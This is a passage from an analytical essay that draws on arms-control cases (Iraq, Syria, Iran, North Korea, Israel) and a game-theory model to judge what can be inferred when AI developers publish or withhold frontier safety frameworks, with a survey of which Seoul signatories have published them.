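Holtom and colleagues list reasons for the decline that have nothing to do with concealment: states lack trained staff, have other reports to write, and don't see how the register helps them with terrorism or organised crime. In 2016, a group of United Nations experts recommended a simple remedy, a "rolling" nil report. A state that doesn't plan to import or export major weapons can file one report to cover up to three years.

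A nil report covers only what the UN asked about. A state that builds its own tanks can truthfully report no imports, and the UN only invites it to list what it buys from its own factories. Four states did so for 2021. Reports also vary in detail. Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, while Belarus specified that the four jets it sent to Serbia were MiG-29s.

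An international arms sale involves two parties, so if one state doesn't report it, the other's report can still reveal it. In its report for 2007, Ukraine listed tanks, artillery and small arms that it had delivered to Kenya. When pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya in 2008, investigators used the public record to help establish that at least some of the arms had gone on to South Sudan. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a cloud provider, auditor or large customer that publishes its own account of the developer's safety tests.

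AI developers have no standard nil report. A company that signed the Seoul commitments but has stopped building frontier models could state publicly every year that it trains no models the commitments cover. A company with models near the frontier but no framework could state that it has none, though it would have little reason to. If some companies made these statements, customers and regulators would have grounds to be more suspicious of those that made neither.

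### How Iraq passed its inspections

Most states have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits.

Before 1991, Iraq passed these checks. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium.

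The Iraqi accounts the IAEA had checked were largely correct but far from complete. The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice inspectors had little information about undeclared sites and little ability to enter them. Their failure to find undeclared material was therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Suppose the chance of a hidden programme is 10%. If inspectors would find it only 5% of the time, a clean inspection lowers the chance to about 9.5%. If they would find it 80% of the time, the same result lowers it to about 2%.

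In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can choose to add to their existing safeguards agreements. Those that do must report on their uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already at a nuclear site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves, which are very hard to clean away.

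The protocol lets the IAEA investigate whether a state has nuclear activities that it never declared. The agency can conclude that a state has none only if both agreements are in force and the agency has done enough checking under them. It compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research. It must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or kept undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For states without the protocol, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

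The agency doesn't automatically draw the wider conclusion when a state adopts the protocol. For 2023, it drew that conclusion for only a little over half of the states that had both agreements in force. It was still evaluating the evidence for the rest, which is not an accusation.

Comparing a company's published AI framework with the test reports it chose to release is similar to the IAEA's work in Iraq. To judge whether the reports are complete, an outsider would need something more, such as records of computing use, interviews with staff, or permission to run their own tests.

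### Checking South Africa's account

South Africa was an unusual test of these ideas because it had built nuclear weapons and given them up before any inspector arrived. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October, but the treaty didn't require it to explain what the material had been for. In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them all before joining.

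Inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had not kept back enough uranium for a seventh bomb. It had started a seventh weapon, and it had destroyed many documents about the weapons before the announcement. But it still had years of operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors used these to estimate how much uranium the plant could have produced and compared the result with the declared stock. They also interviewed former staff, visited the buildings where the bombs had been made, and watched South Africa disable the test shafts it had drilled in the Kalahari desert.

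At first the figures didn't quite match, but further study of the plant's records and waste brought them close enough to satisfy the agency. In 1993 it reported no indication that the list was incomplete or that any of the programme survived. It couldn't be certain, because nobody can measure a decade of past production exactly. Its confidence depended heavily on South Africa's cooperation, which included access to places that inspectors had no automatic right to enter.

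The records and access made a claim of absence believable. Iraq had a much harder time being believed after 1991 because it could not document the destruction of many of its weapons. An AI developer that wants outsiders to believe it has no unreported test failures should keep dated records of the tests it ran, including those it doesn't plan to publish.

### Syria's incomplete list

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The declaration briefly looked like a success for disarmament.

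Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to compare it with samples, documents and interviews. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration, adding, among other things, a plant for making the poison ricin. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled only seven. The rest involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not accounted for. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

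President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. From March 2025, OPCW teams visited declared and undeclared sites, took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. The OPCW announced that more than 100 sites might have been involved, on top of the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Some of these may turn out not to have been involved, and fighting, looting and air strikes may have destroyed evidence at others. Even so, the declaration clearly left out a good deal.

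Syria's declaration was partly false but still useful. Inspectors removed a large stockpile because Syria had listed it, and each later contradiction gave them a specific question to ask the government. However, destroying everything on the list did not prove that nothing was left.

The laboratory players described earlier made a similar mistake about hidden numbers. The inspectors avoided it because they could check Syria's declarations against samples, whereas readers of an AI framework usually have only the developer's statements.

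### Iran after June 2025

Iran's reports to the IAEA were incomplete at first and later missing. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work at several undeclared sites until the early 2000s, some of it with undeclared nuclear material. On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later bombed its main enrichment sites.

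Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country. They later returned to some undamaged facilities. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement after the UN restored sanctions and the board passed another resolution against Iran in November.

By November 2025, Iran had not reported on the condition of the bombed sites or the material in them. The IAEA's last estimate, for the day the attacks began, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By the agency's standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last inspection to the present. Even if inspectors returned, they would have to rebuild their records of the material.

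Iran's silence is weak evidence that it has decided to build a bomb. A government planning to build one would hide the material, but a government that had just been bombed might also refuse to say where the material was, for fear of more strikes. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the ground for the attack. If both kinds of government would be almost certain to stay silent, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

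The lack of reports is still dangerous. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had moved this uranium. Afterwards they might have missed it, so other governments had to plan for a move without knowing whether one had become more likely. With so much at stake, even a small chance that Iran has moved the uranium justifies demanding access.

### Which missing reports were a warning

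North Korea is the clearest case in which a missing report pointed to a hidden programme. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the deadline. In its first declaration, it reported separating only about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times. When the agency asked in 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

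Dozens of other states were also late with their agreements, but most were small countries with no nuclear industry and almost nothing to report, so their delay was harmless. North Korea didn't have that excuse, because it had a reactor at Yongbyon that satellites could photograph. The delay alone was weak evidence, but together with the reactor it was a good reason to worry.

The states that didn't report to the arms register differed in a similar way. In the register's fifth year, according to the Acronym Institute, the states that had reported before but not yet that year included Bhutan, Jamaica and Nepal. Egypt, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all among the world's 25 largest arms importers, weren't regular participants. Only the second group was known to be buying many weapons. SIPRI later found that participation was particularly low in regions with tension and conflict,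 where the information would have mattered most. Buying tanks is legal, so those governments may have been protecting military secrets rather than breaking any rule.

Fewer states stay silent when they have a legal duty to report, but some still do. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report their arms transfers every year. Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) notes that only 68% had reported for 2024 by the time its researchers began their analysis.

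The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and Iran all withheld something from the reports they filed. North Korea eventually filed a report too, and inspectors learned more from its false figures than from the years of delay. We can't tell from these cases how often states with secrets stay silent, because they include only the programmes that outsiders discovered. But an observer who worried only about the states that hadn't filed would have missed some of the most serious cases.

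A powerful model that anyone can see is the AI equivalent of the reactor at Yongbyon. A company that releases one can't explain a missing framework by saying it has nothing dangerous to manage. Observers should therefore start with companies that have near-frontier models, whether or not those companies have published a framework, and look for evidence not selected by the companies themselves.

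## Deliberate ambiguity about weapons: Iraq and Israel

Strategic opacity means deliberately withholding information about a capability or practice, or leaving open whether it exists, to gain from other people's doubt. Israel has done this with nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Iraq's case is less clear. Foreign governments took gaps in its paperwork as signs of weapons it no longer had, and war followed in 2003.

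From outside, opacity can look like several other things.

| Behaviour | What the government does | What it wants others to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secrecy | Withholds details, whether or not anyone is curious about them | Nothing in particular |
| Lying | States something false, as Moscow did when it blamed anthrax deaths on bad meat | The false statement |
| Missing records | Tells the truth but can't prove it | The truth |
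| Strategic opacity | Leaves a question open that it could settle | That the answer might be yes |

A government that kept a bomb completely secret would deter nobody, so deliberate ambiguity works only if rivals suspect that a bomb exists. An observer can test for deliberate ambiguity by asking whether the government could settle the question, whether it refuses even when refusing harms it, and whether anyone who learned the answer would treat the government worse.

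### How Iraq lost the means to prove its case

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's right to export oil depend on giving up its banned weapons under inspection. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid the rest, along with its biological and nuclear programmes. The inspectors were more thorough than it had expected. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein told his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons before the inspectors found them.

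Iraq did not document the destruction. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the official American report on the post-war search for weapons, says that Saddam usually gave such orders by word of mouth. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the head of the search, Charles Duelfer, as warning that "one should not look for much of an audit trail". One of Saddam's advisers later thought the secret destruction had hurt Iraq about as much as the decision to invade Kuwait.

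When Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraqi officials feared he would reveal a hidden archive of weapons documents. They burned about a quarter of it and planted the rest on his chicken farm to make it look as if he had hidden it. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had just thrown dirt over them. The documents showed that Iraq had been deceiving the inspectors for four years, which made its later claims to have disclosed everything even harder to believe.

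In 1998 inspectors found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it had declared. Hans Blix, who later led the UN inspections, put the difference at 6,500 bombs, enough to hold about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden those bombs, destroyed them in 1991 or miscounted.

### The declaration of December 2002

In November 2002 the Security Council demanded a new and complete declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages a month later and maintained that it had no banned weapons. Blix told the Council that most of the pages reprinted old documents and that he saw no new evidence to settle the open questions. He also warned about the missing 1,000 tonnes: "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

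The US State Department was less cautious, and within two weeks it published a list of omissions from Iraq's declaration. It asked why Iraq was hiding its attempts to buy uranium from Niger and complained that Iraq had said nothing about its mobile biological weapons factories. The documents behind the Niger story turned out to be forgeries. The claim about the factories came mainly from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Washington had faulted Iraq for not declaring factories that didn't exist.

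UN inspectors made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no active programme to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This should have lowered suspicion somewhat. An observer who was 90% sure of hidden weapons, and who gave the inspectors an even chance of finding them, should then have been about 82% sure.

### What the investigators found

After the invasion, the American government sent the Iraq Survey Group, about 1,500 people, to look for the weapons, according to the National Security Archive. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not tried to restart its nuclear programme. The only chemical weapons the group recovered dated from before the Gulf War. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he couldn't completely rule out leftover stocks but thought them unlikely.

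The presidential WMD Commission then examined how American intelligence had gone wrong. Its 2005 *Case Study* traces an official estimate from October 2002 that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Analysts had based it largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on how much its factories could produce. They also thought Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the previous year, because satellite images showed more activity at ammunition depots. But the analysts didn't know that the agencies had more than doubled their coverage of suspected weapons sites, and some of the apparent increase may have come from having more images.

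The argument from silence failed here because outsiders had little reason to expect a record of the destruction. Iraq was hiding the weapons from inspectors, and Saddam gave his orders orally. If such a government would document the destruction 10% of the time, missing records raise the chance that it kept its weapons only from 50% to 53%.

The analysts also treated evidence against hidden weapons as evidence of Iraqi cunning. Iraq said some aluminium tubes it was trying to buy were for rockets, and they matched the dimensions and material of tubes in rockets it had already declared. Most agencies nonetheless believed the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The WMD Commission called this "a theory that almost could not be disproved". An observer who becomes more suspicious whether or not weapons are found learns nothing from the search.

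The commission still considered the original suspicion reasonable, given how often Iraq had lied. It doubted that even a source close to Saddam could have settled the matter, since only six or seven officials probably knew that he had halted the programmes. It complained that in 12 years the agencies had not written a single analysis of whether he might have given up his weapons. Several informants had said before the war that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers tended to discard such reports as disinformation. The agencies did better on missiles, whose existence and range they could partly check from outside the country.

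### How much doubt Saddam wanted

Several of Saddam's associates said he wanted to keep Iran guessing about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He feared that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran, and he thought the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a study of captured Iraqi records and interviews. According to that study, when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

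Other evidence points against a deliberate bluff. Iraq officially denied having the weapons, which is hard to square with wanting others to believe it had them. Saddam repeatedly told his ministers to stay away from weapons work, and officials made scientists sign statements that they had handed over their documents, sometimes under threat of death. His commanders saw Iran as more of a long-term danger than an immediate one. According to the CIA chapter, Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and one former minister attributed his reluctance to admit weakness to ego. Many of these witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution.

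Some of Iraq's obstruction had nothing to do with weapons. Saddam's security service told its officers to hide war plans, staff lists, financial data and anything about his family when inspectors came. Inspectors who were kept out could not tell this ordinary secrecy from an effort to hide weapons.

Saddam probably valued Iran's doubt and was unwilling to give it up, but the evidence doesn't show that he planned the confusion from the start. Iraq's behaviour therefore only partly meets the tests for opacity. Refusing to cooperate certainly hurt Iraq, since it prolonged the sanctions. But by the late 1990s Iraq could no longer fully prove that it had disarmed, even if it wanted to, because it had destroyed the weapons and kept no proper records. The deception also misled Saddam's own generals, who were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Some still expected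 him to produce them during the invasion.

Iraq could not prove to Washington that it was weak without also revealing this to Tehran. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a similar situation, in which a state faces one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to attack if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity is a sensible choice for the state depends on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

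### Israel's unannounced bomb

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its leaders have said since the 1960s that it will not be the first country to introduce them to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. By that definition, Israel could have a bomb without breaking its promise. Israel has also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't have to declare all its nuclear material to inspectors.

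Almost all outside governments and experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons. Israel built a reactor near Dimona with French help, and American visitors in the 1960s never saw the underground plant where Israel is thought to extract plutonium. A US intelligence estimate from 1974, now declassified, concluded that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, citing its uranium purchases, some of them clandestine, and its spending on missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave the Sunday Times photographs from inside Dimona. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. SIPRI estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads, but outsiders have to base such estimates on how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

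Israel's silence hardly affects whether people think it has the bomb, but it leaves them unsure how many warheads it has and when it would use them. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a report on a Columbia University seminar, calls Israel's case particularly puzzling because one would normally expect a country with powerful weapons to show them to its enemies.

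Israel may stay ambiguous because other governments find it easier to tolerate a bomb they suspect than one they have to acknowledge. An announcement would put pressure on Israel's neighbours to build their own, and on Washington to apply its laws against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1969 the United States reportedly agreed to stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as Israel neither tested nor announced a weapon. According to Baliga and Sjöström, a North Korean deputy foreign minister once gave a similar reason for ambiguity, telling visiting American scientists that the United States might act against North Korea if they went home and confirmed its weapons.

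### A model of why both sides of the secret stay silent

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one. The small power starts without advanced weapons and may secretly invest in them, though the investment can fail. It can then allow or refuse inspections, which are always accurate.

Neither side is sure what the other wants. The big power may be a dove, which doesn't want to attack even an unarmed state; a hawk, which attacks even an armed one; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak. The small power is usually "normal", but there is a small chance it is what the economists call "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors who can find weapons still can't tell whether a government is crazy in this sense.

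Suppose, for example, that the big power's gain from attacking, *a*, is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and that one small power in ten is crazy.

| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | Big power gets *a* − 6, small power loses 0.5 | Big power gets *a*, small power loses 10.5 |
| Big power doesn't attack | Big power loses 1 if the small power is normal and 11 if it is crazy | Neither gains or loses |

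If every small power tries to arm, the big power loses 2 on average by leaving an armed one alone. If it knows a small power is armed, it therefore attacks only when *a* is above 4, and if it knows the small power is unarmed, it attacks when *a* is above 0. Half of big powers are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks.

An unarmed state refuses inspection because opportunists would attack if they knew it had no weapons. An armed state refuses because revealing its weapons could also get it attacked. In the version of the game where nobody allows inspections, a state that suddenly shows its weapons looks crazy, since crazy governments gain most from keeping their weapons in peacetime. The big power loses 11 if it leaves a crazy state armed, so every type of big power would attack, including the doves.

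This is why silence doesn't unravel as it did with Grossman's boxes of apples. A seller who proves that a box is full only looks better, whereas a state that proves it has weapons may look more dangerous. But in another equilibrium of the model, armed states always admit inspectors, so a refusal proves that a state is unarmed. The meaning of a refusal therefore depends on what everyone expects.

Suppose the small power's weapons programme costs 2.25 and succeeds half the time. If it knows that inspectors will reveal the result, it expects to lose 5.25 by staying unarmed and about 4.9 by trying to arm, so it tries. Without inspections, weapons are worth the cost only if the chance of attack is at least 45%. In equilibrium, the chance is exactly 45%, and a third of normal states try to arm.

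| | Inspections reveal everything | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Small powers that try to arm | 100% | 40% |
| Small powers that end up armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 50% | 45% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 10% | 45% |
| Overall chance of attack | 30% | 45% |

Ambiguity deters a few opportunists from attacking an unarmed state and greatly reduces the spread of weapons. It also leads others to attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had seen its weapons. In this example, every type of big power and a normal small power still prefer ambiguity. But Baliga and Sjöström judge outcomes by what the two leaders want, and some leaders want to attack, so an outcome that suits both can involve more wars.

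The benefit of ambiguity depends on how much weapons cost. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't try to arm even under inspection, the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has. Talk can sometimes help when weapons are very cheap. Opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks send friendly messages, because an inspection wouldn't change their minds and they want the small power to stay unarmed. If hawks are too common, the small power stops trusting these messages.

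Iraq resembled the model's unarmed state that relies on doubt about its weapons. The United States attacked it partly out of fear that it would give weapons to terrorists, which is the danger the crazy type represents. But a state in the model can end the doubt at any time by admitting infallible inspectors. Iraq faced inspectors whom the United States didn't trust, and it had destroyed much of what they needed to check. Israel fits the model less closely because almost everyone already believes it is armed.

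### When the fear runs the other way

Silence about AI safety may hide the absence of any safety practice. A developer with no safety practice is in the same position as the unarmed state, because it gains if customers and regulators think it might have one. It might therefore prefer saying nothing to admitting that it has none.

A careful developer has much less reason to stay silent than an armed state does, because customers and regulators don't usually punish a company for proving that it tests its models. Its silence is therefore more suspicious than that of a state with a bomb. But a developer may have reason to stay silent if the document would also reveal a dangerous capability. If it describes elaborate safeguards for a model that can help build weapons, a government may start to worry about the model and about whether the company can be trusted with it.

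Observers could easily repeat the mistake about Iraq's records when judging an AI company. A small company may make its safety decisions in conversation and write little down, so an observer should check whether it documents other important decisions before concluding anything from a missing policy. Observers should also decide in advance what would reassure them. If they dismiss every published framework as public relations and treat every missing one as an admission of guilt, no evidence can count against their theory, much as with the theory about the aluminium tubes.

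American policy held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, but the WMD Commission thought intelligence analysts should have judged the evidence without presuming that Iraq still had the weapons. A regulator can likewise refuse to let a developer release a model until the developer demonstrates its safety practice, without believing that the practice is missing.

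## Which AI developers have published a safety framework

How much an observer can infer from a missing framework depends partly on how many comparable developers have one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the Seoul summit in May 2024. The other thirteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit still had to write theirs. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

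Companies had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024, then counted twelve in both March and December 2025. The deadline seems to have prompted a burst of publication, after which companies revised their frameworks but no new company joined the list.

| Home country | Signatories that had published by December 2025 | Signatories that had not |
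|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

Eight of the twenty signatories are in the right-hand column. METR lists six of them as having published no framework, and treats IBM and Samsung separately because they published related documents.

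The Future of Life Institute has more recent evidence, up to June 2026, on nine companies that it chose mainly for the capability of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. Z.ai and Mistral were sixteen months past the deadline, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. The latest count for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute is still METR's from December 2025.

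Four newer laboratories are neither among the twenty signatories nor among the companies whose frameworks METR counted. Former OpenAI leaders founded two of them, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, after the Seoul summit. The others are Reflection AI, an American start-up that has promised open models, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. METR presents its twelve frameworks as all the existing examples, which is some evidence that these laboratories had no published framework in December 2025. But all twelve came from signatories, so METR may have searched hardest among companies that had promised to publish.

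### xAI's two deadlines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline only in form. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened, xAI (2025) published a framework with "DRAFT" printed across its pages. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it set no conditions for anything xAI was already building. Most of its thresholds were placeholders. On MASK, for example, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, a model had to lie less than "X%" of the time, with 50% as a suggested figure.

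xAI planned to publish an updated version of its draft framework within three months. xAI (2025) reissued the draft on 20 February with the same promise, which made the deadline 20 May at the latest. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still urged xAI to improve its "current draft". xAI (2025) dated its fuller framework 20 August, three months after that deadline.

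In the meantime, xAI had released a new flagship model, Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that it came without a system card and that xAI didn't answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had done the tests properly.

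An observer in July 2025 could therefore find neither a finished framework nor a test report from xAI. Anyone who inferred that xAI did no testing would have been wrong if Hendrycks was right. The blank thresholds in xAI's only published framework better supported the conclusion that the company had not settled which results would stop a release.

The August version set only one of the draft's eleven thresholds. It allowed xAI to deploy a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which was the draft's example figure. It also added a new threshold, that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Difficulty in choosing numbers therefore probably doesn't explain much of the delay.

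xAI has been more punctual when someone else set the date. Its first draft appeared on the opening day of the summit. xAI (2025) dated a later rewrite 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and declared that it complied with that law. xAI (2026) put another version into effect on 30 June 2026.

### What might explain who publishes

Whether a company has published a safety framework correlates most closely with its home country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's sample, all five American companies had published and none of the other four had, if Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it. But country can't be the whole explanation, because the United Arab Emirates and South Korea each have one signatory that published and one that didn't.

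The Chinese companies are the most consistent in not publishing a safety framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba. They had a template to work from. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Seventeen Chinese companies had also pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before making them public.

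A more likely reason is that Chinese developers already have to register many public-facing models with the government and pass a security assessment, so they answer to a regulator more than to the public. Zhang and colleagues add that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. If so, DeepSeek already does at least some of what a framework would describe.

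Company size explains very little about which developers have published a safety framework. Magic, a small start-up, published one, while Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, did not. IBM and Samsung have far more staff than Cohere, but of the three, METR counts only Cohere as having published a framework.

Closeness to the frontier may explain which companies published first better than which followed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three, as might be expected, since companies nearest the frontier have the most dangerous models to manage. But seven of METR's twelve publishers, including Naver, Cohere and G42, are not among the nine companies in the institute's index, and four of those nine have not published a framework.

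A more promising explanation is that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have all released the weights of major models. Developers cannot take back released weights, so promising to keep a dangerous ability behind safeguards may amount to promising not to release the model at all. That could be very expensive for a company whose business depends on open models.

Releasing a model's weights may make a safety framework less attractive to a developer, but it doesn't rule one out. Meta published its framework when it was best known for open models. OpenAI has also released open weights. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it said it had fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss on biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous other people could make it.

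The Seoul promise seems to have mattered too. All twelve publishers signed it at some point, and the number of frameworks rose from three to twelve between August 2024 and March 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before they signed. Seven of the thirteen original signatories that had yet to publish went on to do so. Some of the seven may have been planning a framework anyway and signed because the promise required little extra work, so even this modest rate may overstate the effect of signing.

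Upcoming legal requirements better explain why developers revised their frameworks than why they first published them. METR had counted twelve frameworks six months before California's governor signed the state's law in September 2025. As the American and European compliance dates approached, all five publishers in the institute's sample issued fuller versions. Signing the EU's Code of Practice doesn't reliably predict whether a developer has published a framework, since Meta has a public framework but declined to sign, and Mistral signed but has no public framework.

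### What so few companies can show

With twenty companies, an apparent pattern may be a coincidence. If home country made no difference and every set of twelve publishers was equally likely, at least nine of the twelve would still be American about 4% of the time. In the institute's sample of nine companies, the five publishers would be the five American companies about 0.8% of the time.

These figures overstate the evidence against coincidence. If an observer tries six unrelated explanations, each with a 4% chance of fitting this well by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 22%. Companies also read each other's frameworks and respond to the same governments, so their decisions aren't independent. The result for the smaller sample is also fragile, since the 0.8% would rise to about 5% if Mistral published a framework.

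The sample also cannot separate country from openness as explanations for the lack of a framework, because all four companies without one are based outside the United States and have released the weights of major models. An American company that relied on open models and published no framework would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would a Chinese company that kept its models closed and published one.

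The counts measure publication rather than safety practice, and adding more companies would not change that. Suppose half of the twenty signatories are careful. The eight silent ones might be two careful companies and six careless ones, in which case a careless company is three times as likely to be silent as a careful one. Or they might be four of each, and an observer could learn nothing from a company's silence about whether it is careful. METR's list would be the same in both cases. To tell which is true, an observer needs evidence about what the silent companies do, such as the report of DeepSeek's private tests.

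### Errors in the trackers

Observers who rely on someone else's list also repeat its mistakes. A table in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. In December 2025, METR listed Z.ai among the companies that had not published one. When the institute surveyed companies again in 2026, Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Unless Z.ai had published a framework and withdrawn it, the 2025 entry was wrong. The institute may have mistaken an internal document for a published one, or counted a joint pledge as the company's own framework.

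Such a mistake can reverse an observer's conclusion. In the earlier example of an industry where careful organisations usually publish, one wrong table entry would change the estimated chance that an organisation has a safety practice from 25% to 88%.

The institute corrected Z.ai's entry in its 2026 index but made other small errors. Its table lists Google DeepMind's framework as still being implemented, although the company said in its survey answer, printed in the same report, that the framework is fully implemented. Elsewhere the report refers to "the eight companies" and then names nine. Neither error affects the count of published frameworks, but they are a good reason to check an entry before relying on it.

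METR lists Inflection as having no framework, but the bibliography of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) includes a page by Inflection called "Our policy on frontier safety". METR may have missed the page or decided that it wasn't a framework for severe risks. The bibliography also includes an overview of safety policies that Meta prepared for the UK's 2023 AI summit, more than a year before METR counted a framework from Meta. A company can therefore have a published safety policy in the broad sense and still be missing from a list of frameworks.

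Some sources are also misleading about dates. xAI published its fuller framework six months after the Seoul deadline, which it shared with the other signatories, and three months after the deadline it had set for itself. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, mistakenly writes that it came six months after the company's "self-imposed deadline". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the impression that all twelve companies published their frameworks after the Seoul summit, but three had published before it.

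METR's March 2025 count of twelve developers with published frameworks included xAI, whose framework was a draft, so someone who required a finished framework would have counted eleven. Observers should read each document to check whether it is final, which models it covers and whose deadline it was meant to meet.

### Breaking a promise to publish

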